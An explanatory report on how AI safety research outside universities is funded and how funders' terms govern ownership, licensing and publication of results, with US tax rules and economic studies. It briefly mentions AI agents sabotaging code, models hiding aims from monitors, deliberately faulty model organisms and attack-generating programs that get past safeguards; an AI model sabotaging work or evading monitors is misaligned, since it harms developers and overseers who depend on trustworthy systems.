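# Paying for AI safety research outside universities: funding sources and who owns the results

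## Who pays for safety research outside universities, and what they can ask for in return

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes training models to do what people intend, testing them for dangerous abilities, and monitoring them in use. Universities do part of this research. Nonprofits and companies do much of the rest, and some people work alone on small grants. Few of these groups could support themselves on revenue from customers, so they depend on funders, who can set terms on what happens to the results.

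Those terms are harder to handle outside a university. Universities employ people to read research contracts and to decide what to patent or license. A nonprofit with six staff usually has nobody in that role, so it can easily promise one funder that it will publish a piece of software and then promise an investor that nobody else has it.

### Who does the work

Nonprofits have no shareholders and must spend their money on their stated purpose. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to restrain models that may be working against their operators, and Epoch AI is one that tracks AI progress. The newest large one, Resolution, is led by Geoffrey Irving and works on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intent.

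Big AI developers run their own safety teams, fund them from revenue and investment, and ordinarily own what those teams produce. Small start-ups sell testing, monitoring or security tools. Some companies of both kinds are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a US legal form that lets a company sell shares but requires it to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The best known is OpenAI, whose operating company became a PBC in October 2025 under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

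Independent researchers work alone or in organisations of about two people, and their grants are correspondingly small. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants by 1 November, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds the field. The average grant was about $7,200.

### Where the money comes from

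Charitable funders make grants. The largest of these funders by far is Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. AI companies provide cash, computing time and access to their models. The US federal government uses grants, procurement contracts and Other Transactions, which are more flexible agreements whose ownership terms the two sides can negotiate. Other governments run their own programmes, notably Britain's AI Security Institute.

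Accelerators give new organisations a few weeks or months of training and introductions, often with some money, and some take shares in exchange. Investors, meaning venture capital funds and wealthy individuals, buy shares or the right to receive shares later, hoping to sell them at a profit.

A funder's type is a limited guide to its terms, because some funders fit more than one category. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but almost all its wealth is a stake in an AI company. Coefficient Giving makes grants and also invests in for-profit companies. Britain's main alignment fund combines money from government, AI companies, charities and venture capital. A research group therefore has to read the specific agreement, whatever kind of funder is offering it.

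### What a project produces, and which right covers it

Intellectual property (IP) means legal rights over results, and three kinds matter here. Copyright protects the way something is expressed, such as the words of a paper or the lines of a program. It arises automatically and does not cover the underlying ideas. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for up to about twenty years, even if they thought of it independently. The owner has to apply for it country by country, pay for it, and disclose how the invention works. A trade secret is valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It requires no registration, so there is no registration fee, and the protection ends when the information becomes public.

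A single safety project can produce half a dozen kinds of output, and they do not all fall under the same right.

| Output | Right that usually covers it | What others may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Copyright in the text and figures | Use the ideas and findings |
| Code | Copyright in the program as written; trade secret while the source stays private | Write their own program for the same job |
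| Datasets | Copyright in an original selection or arrangement; in the EU and UK, sometimes a separate database right | Gather the same facts themselves |
| Evaluations (tests of a model's abilities or behaviour) | Copyright in the questions and grading code; trade secret in questions held back | Build another test of the same ability |
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | Unsettled; developers rely on secrecy and contracts | Depends largely on what they have agreed to |
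| Methods | Patent, if someone applies and the method qualifies; otherwise secrecy | Use a published method that nobody has patented |

Copyright in model weights is less certain than copyright in code that a person writes. A training run computes the weights, and it is doubtful whether numbers that no human chose count as anyone's expression. A developer who puts a licence on published weights may therefore be relying on a copyright that does not exist. The licence can still hold as a contract against someone who accepted it, but it is much weaker against a stranger who got the file from a third party.

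The same doubt now applies to ordinary code, because US copyright law requires a human author and AI models write a growing share of research software. Copyright can protect what a researcher contributed by designing, selecting and reworking the code, but if a model wrote a whole library from a two-line request, there may be no copyright to own, license or sell.

If an evaluation's questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure. A group may therefore want to keep part of a test secret for scientific rather than commercial reasons, and a funder's demand for full release would damage the work.

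Much of the scientific value of safety research lies in its methods, which are also the easiest results to lose control of. Suppose a group finds a better way to detect deception from a model's internal activity and describes it in a paper. Copyright stops others from copying the paper's wording, but only a patent would stop them from using the technique, and US and European patent offices are wary of claims that amount to mathematics or an abstract idea run on a computer.

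### Ownership, licences, publication and shares

A funder can ask for ownership of the result. The owner decides who may use it, can sell it, and can sue people who use it without permission. If the agreement assigns ownership to the funder, the group that did the work needs the funder's permission to keep using it, unless the agreement says otherwise.

The funder can instead let the group keep ownership and ask for a licence, which is permission to use something that someone else owns. A non-exclusive licence lets the funder use the result and leaves the group free to license it to others. An exclusive licence bars everyone but the holder from using the result, often including the owner. A group that grants an exclusive worldwide licence for the life of a patent still owns the patent in name but keeps very few rights to it. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the US government generally lets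 grant recipients keep the patents on inventions made with its grants and takes a non-exclusive licence to them.

A duty to publish commits the group to making its paper, data or code available, perhaps by a certain date and under a certain kind of licence. The funder may get no more rights than the rest of the public. The duty can leave a group that hoped to sell its code without a business, though a group that never meant to sell anything may only need to spend time tidying the code.

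Shares give an investor a claim on the company's value, and often votes, but no right to take its software. Shareholders can still have a strong indirect influence on what happens to the results, because they usually want the company to keep competitors away from whatever makes it valuable. Nonprofits cannot sell shares, which is one reason some safety groups set up as public benefit corporations.

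A funder can also ask for shares without wanting the profit, though the company's founders still give up that equity. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that by default it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. Manifund reports that the equity goes to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient's funding of AI policy work stays independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect.

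People most often confuse owning results with publishing them. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit with research hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, ran a call for AI projects that closed on 31 October 2026. Grants were typically $30,000 to $100,000, and Manifund states the rule as "All funded work must be open-sourced." Suppose a three-person company wins $80,000 under that rule and writes a tool that monitors AI agents for signs of sabotage. The company owns the code unless the grant agreement transfers the copyright. The rule depends on someone owning the copyright, because an open-source licence is a permission that the copyright holder gives.

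The company therefore owns its code but must release it for free under an open licence. It can still sue anyone who breaks that licence, and it can offer the same code on separate terms to customers who dislike the open ones. It cannot withdraw copies already in circulation or sell anyone exclusive use. The company can truthfully tell an investor that it owns its software, but the investor should also ask whether a competitor can use it for free.

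### How much each source pays

Funding has grown so fast that figures from early 2025 are now misleading. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, a large sum at the time, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It covered 21 areas of technical research, and non-academic organisations could apply. Later that year, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Its September post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (such as training programmes and events) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects the total for 2026 to exceed $1 billion, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

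Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is four times the budget of the entire 2025 call. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) remarked that rounds of this size normally involve venture capital, whereas this was a donation to a nonprofit. No investor gets shares in return, but some of the money is conditional. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base is $108 million, and a further $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

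Manifund's list, last updated on 1 November 2026, is the best available for charitable funding as a whole. Many of its figures are estimates, and their reliability varies a good deal.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Planned allocation to catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from a June announcement |
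| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring material since taken down |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | Ceiling for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100M | Year-end plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from its main round |
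| Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's figure; no 2026 awards announced by 1 November |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Mixed |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million for 2025, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. That total is too high because some of the money is counted twice. Manifund warns of this, citing Coefficient's support for BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. Moskovitz, who is behind Coefficient, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and helping to fund Lightcone Commons. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy,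 according to its page *Grantmaking*. The four grants listed there all went to university researchers, so the totals can't be used to work out how much money reaches groups outside universities.

Estimates differ even for a single funder in a single year. Coefficient's figure for 2025 is $351 million. Manifund's is $409 million because it counts all of two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. The AI fund alone comes to $324 million in Coefficient's public database, which leaves out some large grants. Commitments also exceed a single year's spending because some grants cover several years. Of the grants Coefficient announced in 2026, Redwood Research's $70 million or more covers two years and Epoch AI's $68 million covers three.

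The OpenAI Foundation is the largest uncertainty. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants that year, for all purposes, came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes. In mid-2026, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. He did not say how the money would be divided among these four areas. By 1 November the Foundation had not published a list of those grants or a way for safety groups to apply.

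AI companies announce their support piecemeal, and the amounts do not add up to a meaningful total. OpenAI, separately from the OpenAI Foundation, gave $7.5 million to the British-led Alignment Project in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). Mercor, which sells AI training data, promised $5 million in September for safety research in the US and UK, open to nonprofits, PBCs and small start-ups as well as universities. The largest figure is for NVIDIA's contribution of computing, "valued at $250 million" over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund lists this contribution but leaves it out of its table. A group cannot pay salaries with computing, and the valuation is NVIDIA's own. These figures exclude what AI developers spend on their own safety teams, which is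 probably far more than they give away.

The UK government's AI Security Institute says the Alignment Project has over £27 million in funding and offers grants of up to £1 million, occasionally more. The project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has since named its first 60 recipients. The £27 million combines public money with contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Schmidt Sciences and a venture capital firm.

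The US National Science Foundation has announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years for "X-Labs", independent research teams outside traditional institutions. It will pay them through Other Transactions as they reach agreed milestones. This form of funding suits a safety nonprofit very well, but the first two topics are scientific instruments and quantum hardware. Another federal programme, AI Forge, does fund safety research, with awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control, but its latest call was open only to US universities. Neither figure is a measure of the federal budget for AI safety.

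Funding from accelerators and investors is the hardest to estimate. BlueDot's five-day Incubator Week offers up to $200,000 to teams whose pitch it backs. Halcyon Futures, which makes grants and invests, offers new nonprofits up to $3 million and companies up to $5 million, or sometimes much more. It reports that its organisations have gone on to raise $500 million, but that total covers several years and includes cybersecurity and biosecurity as well as AI safety. Coefficient may soon be a large investor too. It expects its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, according to the Against Malaria Foundation, which is to receive the shares.

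## Deciding which results need an owner

A group that wants investors' money needs something to sell, while a group that takes a grant like Foresight's has to open-source everything the grant pays for. So it makes sense to decide before applying for funding which results to give away, because that decision rules out some funders.

Most code and papers automatically have an owner, so the practical choice is whether to use that ownership to restrict access or charge for it.

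### The case for giving results away

A safety method protects people only where somebody uses it. Suppose a group finds a cheap way to catch AI agents that sabotage the code they are working on, and five large developers run agents that might do this. If the group sells exclusive rights to one developer, the other four cannot use the method. An unmonitored agent could then harm people who had no part in the deal, so the sale is a public concern in a way that most product sales are not.

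The best argument for giving a result an owner is that free tools often go unused. A developer has to connect a monitor to its own systems and reduce false alarms to a bearable number, and it wants someone to call when the monitor breaks. A company with a support team may get a method into more places than a good paper with a code repository would. But a group can also pay someone to help with installation while leaving the code open, if it can find the money.

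Openness also lets outsiders check the work. This matters more in safety than in most software, because a monitor that misses every attack logs no alerts, just like a monitor with no attacks to catch. Customers can't tell the two apart by using the product. Outside researchers who have the code can attack the monitor and see what gets through. An owner can instead hire testers under a confidentiality agreement, but the owner then chooses the testers and usually has a say in what they publish.

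Who has already paid for a result also matters. If a charity spent $80,000 on a tool to make AI developers safer, charging those developers for it seems perverse. A founder could answer that the donor was paying for safety, and that $80,000 covers a prototype but none of the next five years of upkeep. If sales cover the upkeep, the donor gets more for the money. This is a good answer as long as the company keeps serving the donor's purpose, which becomes less certain once it has investors.

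### The case for keeping control

A group that earns revenue from customers depends less on donors. So much of the charitable money comes from Coefficient Giving that a nonprofit it supports may have no other funder to turn to if Coefficient changes its priorities, while a group with forty paying customers can lose one and keep operating.

The drawback is that a product can gradually pull research towards what customers buy. Customers pay to fix problems they have already had, such as leaked data or an agent that deleted the wrong database. Few would pay to learn whether a model two generations from now could hide its aims from its monitors. If a big customer wants a dashboard by March, two of a group's six researchers may have to build it, delaying the long-term project until summer. If the customers are also the developers whose models the group tests, the group can lose a contract over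 an unwelcome finding.

Ownership can also help fund staff and maintenance. A start-up can offer shares to people AI companies are trying to hire. Open tools often go unmaintained after the grant ends and the author takes another job, and the next generation of models then breaks them. OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the web relied on, had a tiny team and very little money when researchers found the Heartbleed bug in it in 2014. The bug had been there for about two years, even though anyone could have inspected the code.

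However, large technology companies then paid for more developers and OpenSSL stayed free, which weakens the case for ownership. The library had lacked money, and selling a product is only one way to get it. Customers also lose an owned tool when the company behind it fails or changes its business, and there may be nobody else with the right to repair it.

Some results are dangerous to release. A program that writes prompts to get past a model's safeguards is as useful to an attacker as to the model's developer. But a group can keep such a program secret without shareholders, and a patent would make the method public. Investors may push the group to accept more customers and ask fewer questions about who they are. In 2025, one public benefit corporation that builds tools for automating safety research planned to keep some of its infrastructure private, both to limit misuse and to stay ahead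 of competitors, while sharing it with vetted researchers. Those two aims would conflict if someone who would fail the vetting offered to pay for access.

### What restrictions did to research on genes and mice

Economists have measured how much ownership slows other people's work in biology. The best-known case concerns human genes. From 1990 the public Human Genome Project worked on sequencing the genome (reading out its chemical letters in order), and from 1996 its laboratories were supposed to post new data online within 24 hours. The company Celera began its own effort in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. Celera controlled the data on 1,682 genes by contract for up to two years, until the public project had sequenced the same genes. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to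 use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 scientific papers on each Celera gene, against 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

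Part of that gap arose because the public project had targeted genes of known medical value first, not because of Celera's terms. To account for this, Williams followed the same genes before and after Celera's control ended, and also compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier research interest in a gene did not predict which year it became public. Overall, she estimated that Celera's control reduced later research and products by 20 to 30%. Because of the extra year of control, scientists still knew less about the 2003 genes several years later, even though the yearly rate of new papers had evened out between the two groups.

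Celera's terms resemble a common software licence, free for research and paid for business, so a safety group shouldn't assume that a research exemption prevents the losses that ownership can cause. Those losses are probably smaller for code than for genes, because a gene has no substitute, whereas a competent programmer can often write another monitoring tool from a published description. They may be closer to those in Celera's case for data that nobody else can collect, such as records of real attacks on a deployed agent.

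Williams also leaves open whether the public would have been better off without Celera. After the company appeared, the public project brought its deadline forward from 2005 to 2003, and getting the whole genome sooner may have been worth more than the lost research.

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice, called Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required researchers to report their progress every year, limited their freedom to share mice with colleagues, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial product they later developed. DuPont kept control of the patents, but in 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, persuaded it to give academics a free licence with very little paperwork and no claim on later work.

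Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, tracked citations to the papers that first described 2,171 kinds of research mouse. The agreements affected only the 130 made with DuPont's techniques. In this working version of the study, yearly citations to the papers on those mice rose by 30% relative to the rest, after enough time for new work to be published. Citations rose by 38% among senior authors who had not cited that mouse before and by 13% among those who had, though the smaller rise could be chance.

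Easier access therefore mainly brought in new people. The agreements also did not appear to inhibit the creation of new mice, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a summary of the published version.

AI safety's close equivalent to these mice is the "model organism", a model trained to have a deliberate fault, such as a hidden goal, so that others can study the fault. DuPont's terms suggest what to avoid when sharing one, especially demands for progress reports and claims on later discoveries. The effect of free access may be weaker for models, because developing a new line of mice took at least 18 months and a well-equipped team can often train a substitute model much faster. The agreements also covered only academics, so the 30% doesn't show how free access would affect companies' products.

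DuPont owned its patents before and after the agreements. A group can likewise own a result and still get much of the benefit of openness, provided the licence is free and simple and places no conditions on later work.

### Do patents matter as much as access?

Evidence on patents is more mixed. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) linked successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to the genes they claimed. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would mislead. Using two methods that account for this, they found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment. One possible reason for the difference from Celera is that anyone can read a published patent, whereas people had to accept Celera's terms before seeing its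 data.

The study nearest to software, Galasso and Schankerman's *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), estimates how striking down a patent affects how often later patents cite it. US patent appeals go to a single court, the Federal Circuit, where a computer picks three judges at random for each case. Some judges strike down patents more readily than others, so chance partly decides which patents survive. Striking down a patent increased citations to it from later patents by about 50%, starting two years after the decision.

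The effect varied widely around that average, and for most patents it was indistinguishable from zero. It appeared in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. It came entirely from large firms' patents, where more small firms built on the invention. Galasso and Schankerman suggest this is because licensing talks break down most often between a large owner and a small newcomer.

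This is mildly reassuring for a six-person safety group, since its own patent would probably hold few people back. A large AI developer's patent might, and a large developer can get a small group's patent by acquiring the group. The comparison is limited because only unusually valuable patents reach an appeal court, and most of what a safety group makes relies on copyright or secrecy, which Galasso and Schankerman did not study. They also measured the effects of removing existing patents, and inventors might have behaved differently if patents had never been available.

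### Small grants that leave ownership with the company

All of this concerns people who want to build on someone else's result. For the group that did the work, the most useful evidence comes from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a US programme of research grants to small companies. Cohen (2026) says SBIR and a sister programme fund problems that are too applied for much academic research, too uncertain for much private capital and too early for ordinary government purchasing. Many safety tools fit that description. The government takes no shares in the company, which keeps its intellectual property, subject to conditions on patents and software.

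Officials at the US Department of Energy rank the applicants in each competition before they know how many will get a grant. The last winner and the first loser are therefore often much alike, and Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, compared companies on either side of the cutoff. A first grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19% and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), also reports that the grant roughly doubled the chance of getting venture capital.

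Howell thinks the grants attracted investors by paying for prototypes, which showed that the technology worked. She doubts that investors treated the grant itself as evidence of a company's quality, because the officials' rankings did not predict which companies would succeed. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won its first grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive told Howell that the proof-of-concept work had helped.

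Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, matched applicants to census records and found that a first grant left companies with about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would otherwise have had. The larger second grant, worth up to $1 million, had no statistically significant effect on either, though the method used to test it was weaker because each competition had so few applicants.

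For a safety start-up, this suggests that a small early grant need not deter investors if the company keeps its results. It doesn't show what effect a compulsory open-source release would have had, because grant winners and losers both kept ownership. Energy companies also need more capital and time than the typical software start-up. If a safety team can build a convincing prototype in a month, $150,000 may change its prospects less than it changed Oscilla's.

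### The argument over for-profit safety work

No causal study compares open with owned AI safety research, or for-profit safety groups with nonprofit ones. Download counts are a poor substitute because they don't distinguish between users. One developer that runs a monitor on every agent it deploys matters more than ten thousand downloads by students. Sales figures are also a poor substitute, since they show that someone will pay but not that anyone is safer.

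Founders have not agreed on this. Of eleven organisations in a London incubation programme for AI safety in winter 2024–25, at least three were companies. At least three others were nonprofits, or expected to become nonprofits, and were open to for-profit work.

Supporters of for-profit work point out that investors have far more money than safety charities, and that a company selling monitoring sees how agents fail in real businesses, which a research nonprofit may struggle to arrange. Critics worry about customers' influence on the work and about who will eventually own the company. Venture investors usually make their money when someone buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. The most likely buyer of a good safety tool may be a large AI developer, which could then stop supplying its rivals. Public benefit status doesn't forbid such a sale.

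There is some causal evidence that the source of money changes what researchers do with their results. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell describes a study of researchers at 22 universities. When their federal funding fell, their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled, their chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved, and they published fewer papers, especially basic and highly cited ones. Howell and her co-authors attribute this partly to a shift towards private funders, whose contracts let them take control of the results. The numbers won't transfer to customers or venture capitalists, who differ from corporate sponsors of university science, but the same risk applies. It matters as much to founders as to people who favour openness, since the researchers lost the chance to build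 companies on their own work.

Results also seem to depend on how tightly the buyer specifies the work. Howell also reports that in US Air Force competitions for small companies, winning increased a company's later venture funding, its patents and the military's use of its technology when companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need, but had no measurable effect on these when the Air Force asked for a particular product. This should concern a safety company that builds whatever its largest customer specifies.

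Nonprofits have this problem too. Their researchers write proposals to suit a funder's preferences, and when one funder dominates, those preferences can shape a whole field. Customers at least disagree with one another. No one knows whether funders or customers do more damage to research, but a large funder could learn something useful by requiring a random half of its grantees to make their results open source, then counting who uses the results from each half two years later.

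### Four questions for each result

On this evidence, free and simple access is a sensible default for anything other researchers will build on. A result needs an active owner when there is a specific reason for one, which a group can usually find by asking four questions. The group should ask them about each result separately, because the answers can differ within a single project.

1. **Who must use it?** If the result does its job only when many developers adopt it, a price or a slow negotiation will cost safety. If each user needs hands-on help, a paid service may reach more of them than a free download.
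2. **What keeps it maintained?** The answer should be a named person and a budget for the two years after the grant ends. "The community" is rarely an answer for a library with thirty users.
3. **What harm could release do?** The group should ask what an attacker would gain, and how soon someone else would publish the same thing anyway. Serious harm overrides the other answers, because nobody can recall a file once it is public.
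4. **Would anyone pay?** A potential customer who has named a price counts as a yes. If nobody would pay, charging for the result brings in nothing and still puts users off.

Delay also does harm, as it did with the Celera genes, so keeping a result for now and deciding later needs a reason and a date. The table applies the questions to an imaginary project on catching sabotage by AI agents.

| Result | Who must use it | What keeps it maintained | Harm from release | Would anyone pay? | Choice |
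|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on the method | Every developer of agents | Needs little upkeep | Low | No | Publish |
| Monitoring code | Every developer of agents | One engineer, updating it for new models | Some, if attackers study it for gaps | For support, perhaps | Release, and sell support |
| Hosted monitoring service | Firms without their own security staff | Subscriptions | Customers' private logs could leak | Yes | Own and charge |
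| Secret test cases | A few trusted testers | Regular replacement | High, as models could train on them | Perhaps | Withhold, and share under agreement |
| Program that generates attacks | Developers' own testing teams | A grant or contract | High | Yes, including the wrong people | Restrict, whoever offers to pay |

A grant that requires full release could pay for the paper and the monitoring code. The group would have to fund the other three results from another source or, before signing the grant, get the funder to exempt them in writing.

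## Applying for charitable grants and reading their open-output terms

Charitable funders tend to favour open results, partly because they accept the case for free access and partly because of tax law. A US charity must serve the public rather than private interests. Publishing results is the easiest way to show this, while a patent licensed to a single AI developer needs more explanation. US tax law doesn't require anyone to release code under an open-source licence, so a funder that asks for this is usually making its own choice, and an applicant can sometimes negotiate.

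### When research counts as serving the public

Most US research nonprofits are exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers charitable, scientific and educational organisations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2019) gives three ways for scientific research to count as being in the public interest. A nonprofit needs only one of them:

- It makes the results, including any patents and copyrights, available to the public "on a nondiscriminatory basis".
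- It does the research for the US government, or for a state or local government.
- It directs the research towards benefiting the public, for example by publishing the scientific information it was set up to obtain.

A nonprofit that offers its monitoring tool to every developer for the same fee appears to pass the first test, because "nondiscriminatory" terms can include a fee. Charging it would still break many funders' open-source terms. Research for a US agency qualifies even if it is never published, but work for Britain's AI Security Institute would have to qualify in one of the other two ways.

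Research can pass the public-benefit test even if the sponsor gets the patents. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, set out the limits in *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), a ruling on a nonprofit whose corporate sponsors owned the patents from the projects they paid for. The research was in the public interest if the nonprofit published its results promptly, waiting only for the sponsor to apply for patents, but not if it agreed to keep results secret or delay them to suit the sponsor's business plans. The publication also had to include nearly everything useful about the results, so the patent document alone was not enough.

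Secret work doesn't automatically end a nonprofit's exemption. The IRS treated it as an unrelated business, which a nonprofit may run as long as it isn't the organisation's main purpose. If a safety nonprofit tests unreleased models under confidentiality agreements, a few such contracts a year are mostly a tax accounting matter. If they make up most of its work, its charitable status may be in doubt. The regulation also excludes routine commercial product testing. A nonprofit that runs the same standard tests on each customer's model is more likely to be excluded than one that invents new tests and publishes them.

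A nonprofit can also lose its status as a scientific organisation if it owns or controls more than an insubstantial share of the patents, copyrights and processes from its research and does not make them available to the public. It can grant an exclusive licence only where that is "the only practicable manner" of getting the result used for the public's benefit. This exception might cover a drug that no company will put through trials without exclusivity, but almost certainly not a monitor that five AI developers could install next month. In *Rev. Rul. 65-1* (1965), the IRS similarly held that work on a new farm machine, whose patents might go only to selected manufacturers, was directed at benefiting those manufacturers and that any benefit to the public was indirect.

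Withholding a small part of a project for safety reasons should cause little trouble under these rules. A group that publishes its method and scores but keeps its test questions secret has made most of its work available. A group whose main product is attack software too dangerous to release has a harder case, because this part of the regulation has no exception for hazardous results. Such a group could argue that secrecy itself benefits the public, or do the work for a US agency. Either way, it should see a tax lawyer before applying for the grant.

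Publishing work openly does not by itself make a project charitable. In *Determination Letter 201505040* (2015), the IRS refused tax exemption to an organisation that built open-source media tools and published the code with user guides. According to a published summary, the IRS saw this as routine product development rather than scientific research. Such letters bind only the applicant, but a safety group that mainly maintains software should describe the research question behind the software rather than rely on its open licence.

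### When a foundation pays a company

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. It can give to a public charity, such as an established research nonprofit, with fairly little paperwork. If it gives to a company, it must exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means making sure the company spends the money on the charitable purpose and being able to prove it.

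The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* sets out the steps for a foundation's grant to a company. Before paying, the foundation looks into the company's history, managers and practices. An officer of the company then signs a commitment to repay anything not spent on the grant's purpose, to report every year on spending and progress, to keep records that the foundation can inspect, and not to use the money for lobbying or elections. The foundation collects the reports and describes the grant in its own tax return.

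If the foundation fails any of these duties, it owes tax on the grant. The IRS ruled that one foundation had failed because it left a grant off its annual return, even though it corrected the mistake in an amended return after the deadline. In another case, the Tax Court found that a trust's paperwork lacked the written commitments. This risk may help explain why foundations with small staffs prefer to fund charities.

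None of these steps concerns intellectual property, but the company has to promise to spend the money only on charitable, scientific or similar purposes, and the foundation needs some way to show that the research was more than product development. A duty to publish is a simple way to show this, which is probably why open-output terms are common in grants to companies. A company that wants to keep some of its code closed should offer the foundation other evidence of public benefit, such as a full technical paper or free use for academics and small developers.

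### Buying shares instead of making a grant

A foundation can also lend money to a company or buy its shares through a program-related investment (PRI). The IRS sets three conditions: the main purpose must be charitable, making money must not be a significant purpose, and influencing legislation or elections must not be a purpose at all. Under *IRC Section 4944(c)*, an investment that meets these conditions is exempt from the 10% tax a foundation pays on investments that put its charitable work at risk.

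The most useful precedent for a research company is a hypothetical example that the Treasury published in the Federal Register (2016). In the example, a drug company could develop a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people in developing countries, but the expected profit is too low. A foundation buys shares in a subsidiary set up to do the work. The subsidiary must sell the vaccine to poor people at a price they can afford, but may charge everyone else the market rate. It must also publish its results promptly, though it may first take the time it needs to secure its patents.

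A safety company could propose a similar arrangement. The foundation would buy shares in the company. The company would own its monitoring method, publish a full account of how it works, offer it cheaply to nonprofits and small developers, and charge large developers the market price. During the consultation on the vaccine example, someone asked the Treasury to remove the publication requirement. The Treasury kept it, but added that investments could still qualify without every element of the example.

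The foundation may make a profit, as long as profit was not a significant reason for investing. In another of the Treasury's examples, a foundation buys shares in a recycling company on the same terms as the first investors, with a chance of a high return. The investment qualifies because the foundation wants to reduce pollution and the company could not raise enough money elsewhere. An investment in a safety start-up that already has offers from three venture funds would be less likely to qualify, because the IRS considers whether investors who care only about profit would accept the same terms.

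The IRS treats a program-related investment (PRI) as a grant for expenditure responsibility, so the foundation has the same paperwork for both. A company's status as a public benefit corporation does not affect whether an investment in it qualifies as a PRI. Investing in a limited liability company can be more complicated, because if the company is taxed as a partnership, tax law treats its activities as the foundation's own. An ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation is therefore generally the better choice for founders who hope for foundation money.

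### Funders' terms, from loosest to strictest

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the loosest published terms. It recommends grants but does not pay them. Companies get their money from a related public benefit corporation, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which distributes the wealth of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Under the five terms of the sample letter for companies, *Grant Funding Award*, a company must use the money for the stated purpose, deliver any agreed reports, protect Tallinn and the corporation against legal claims arising from the company's business, not transfer the grant to anyone else, and accept California law. The letter has no term on ownership, patents or publication.

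The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it may require "stricter commitments to open-source development" from companies outside the US, UK, Canada and Australia, to satisfy US charity law and norms. In its March 2026 answers to applicants, the fund says such conditions are likely. The sample letter covers only Tallinn's money and lacks the repayment promise that a private foundation would need, so a company that wins a grant should confirm who is paying and read the letter it will sign.

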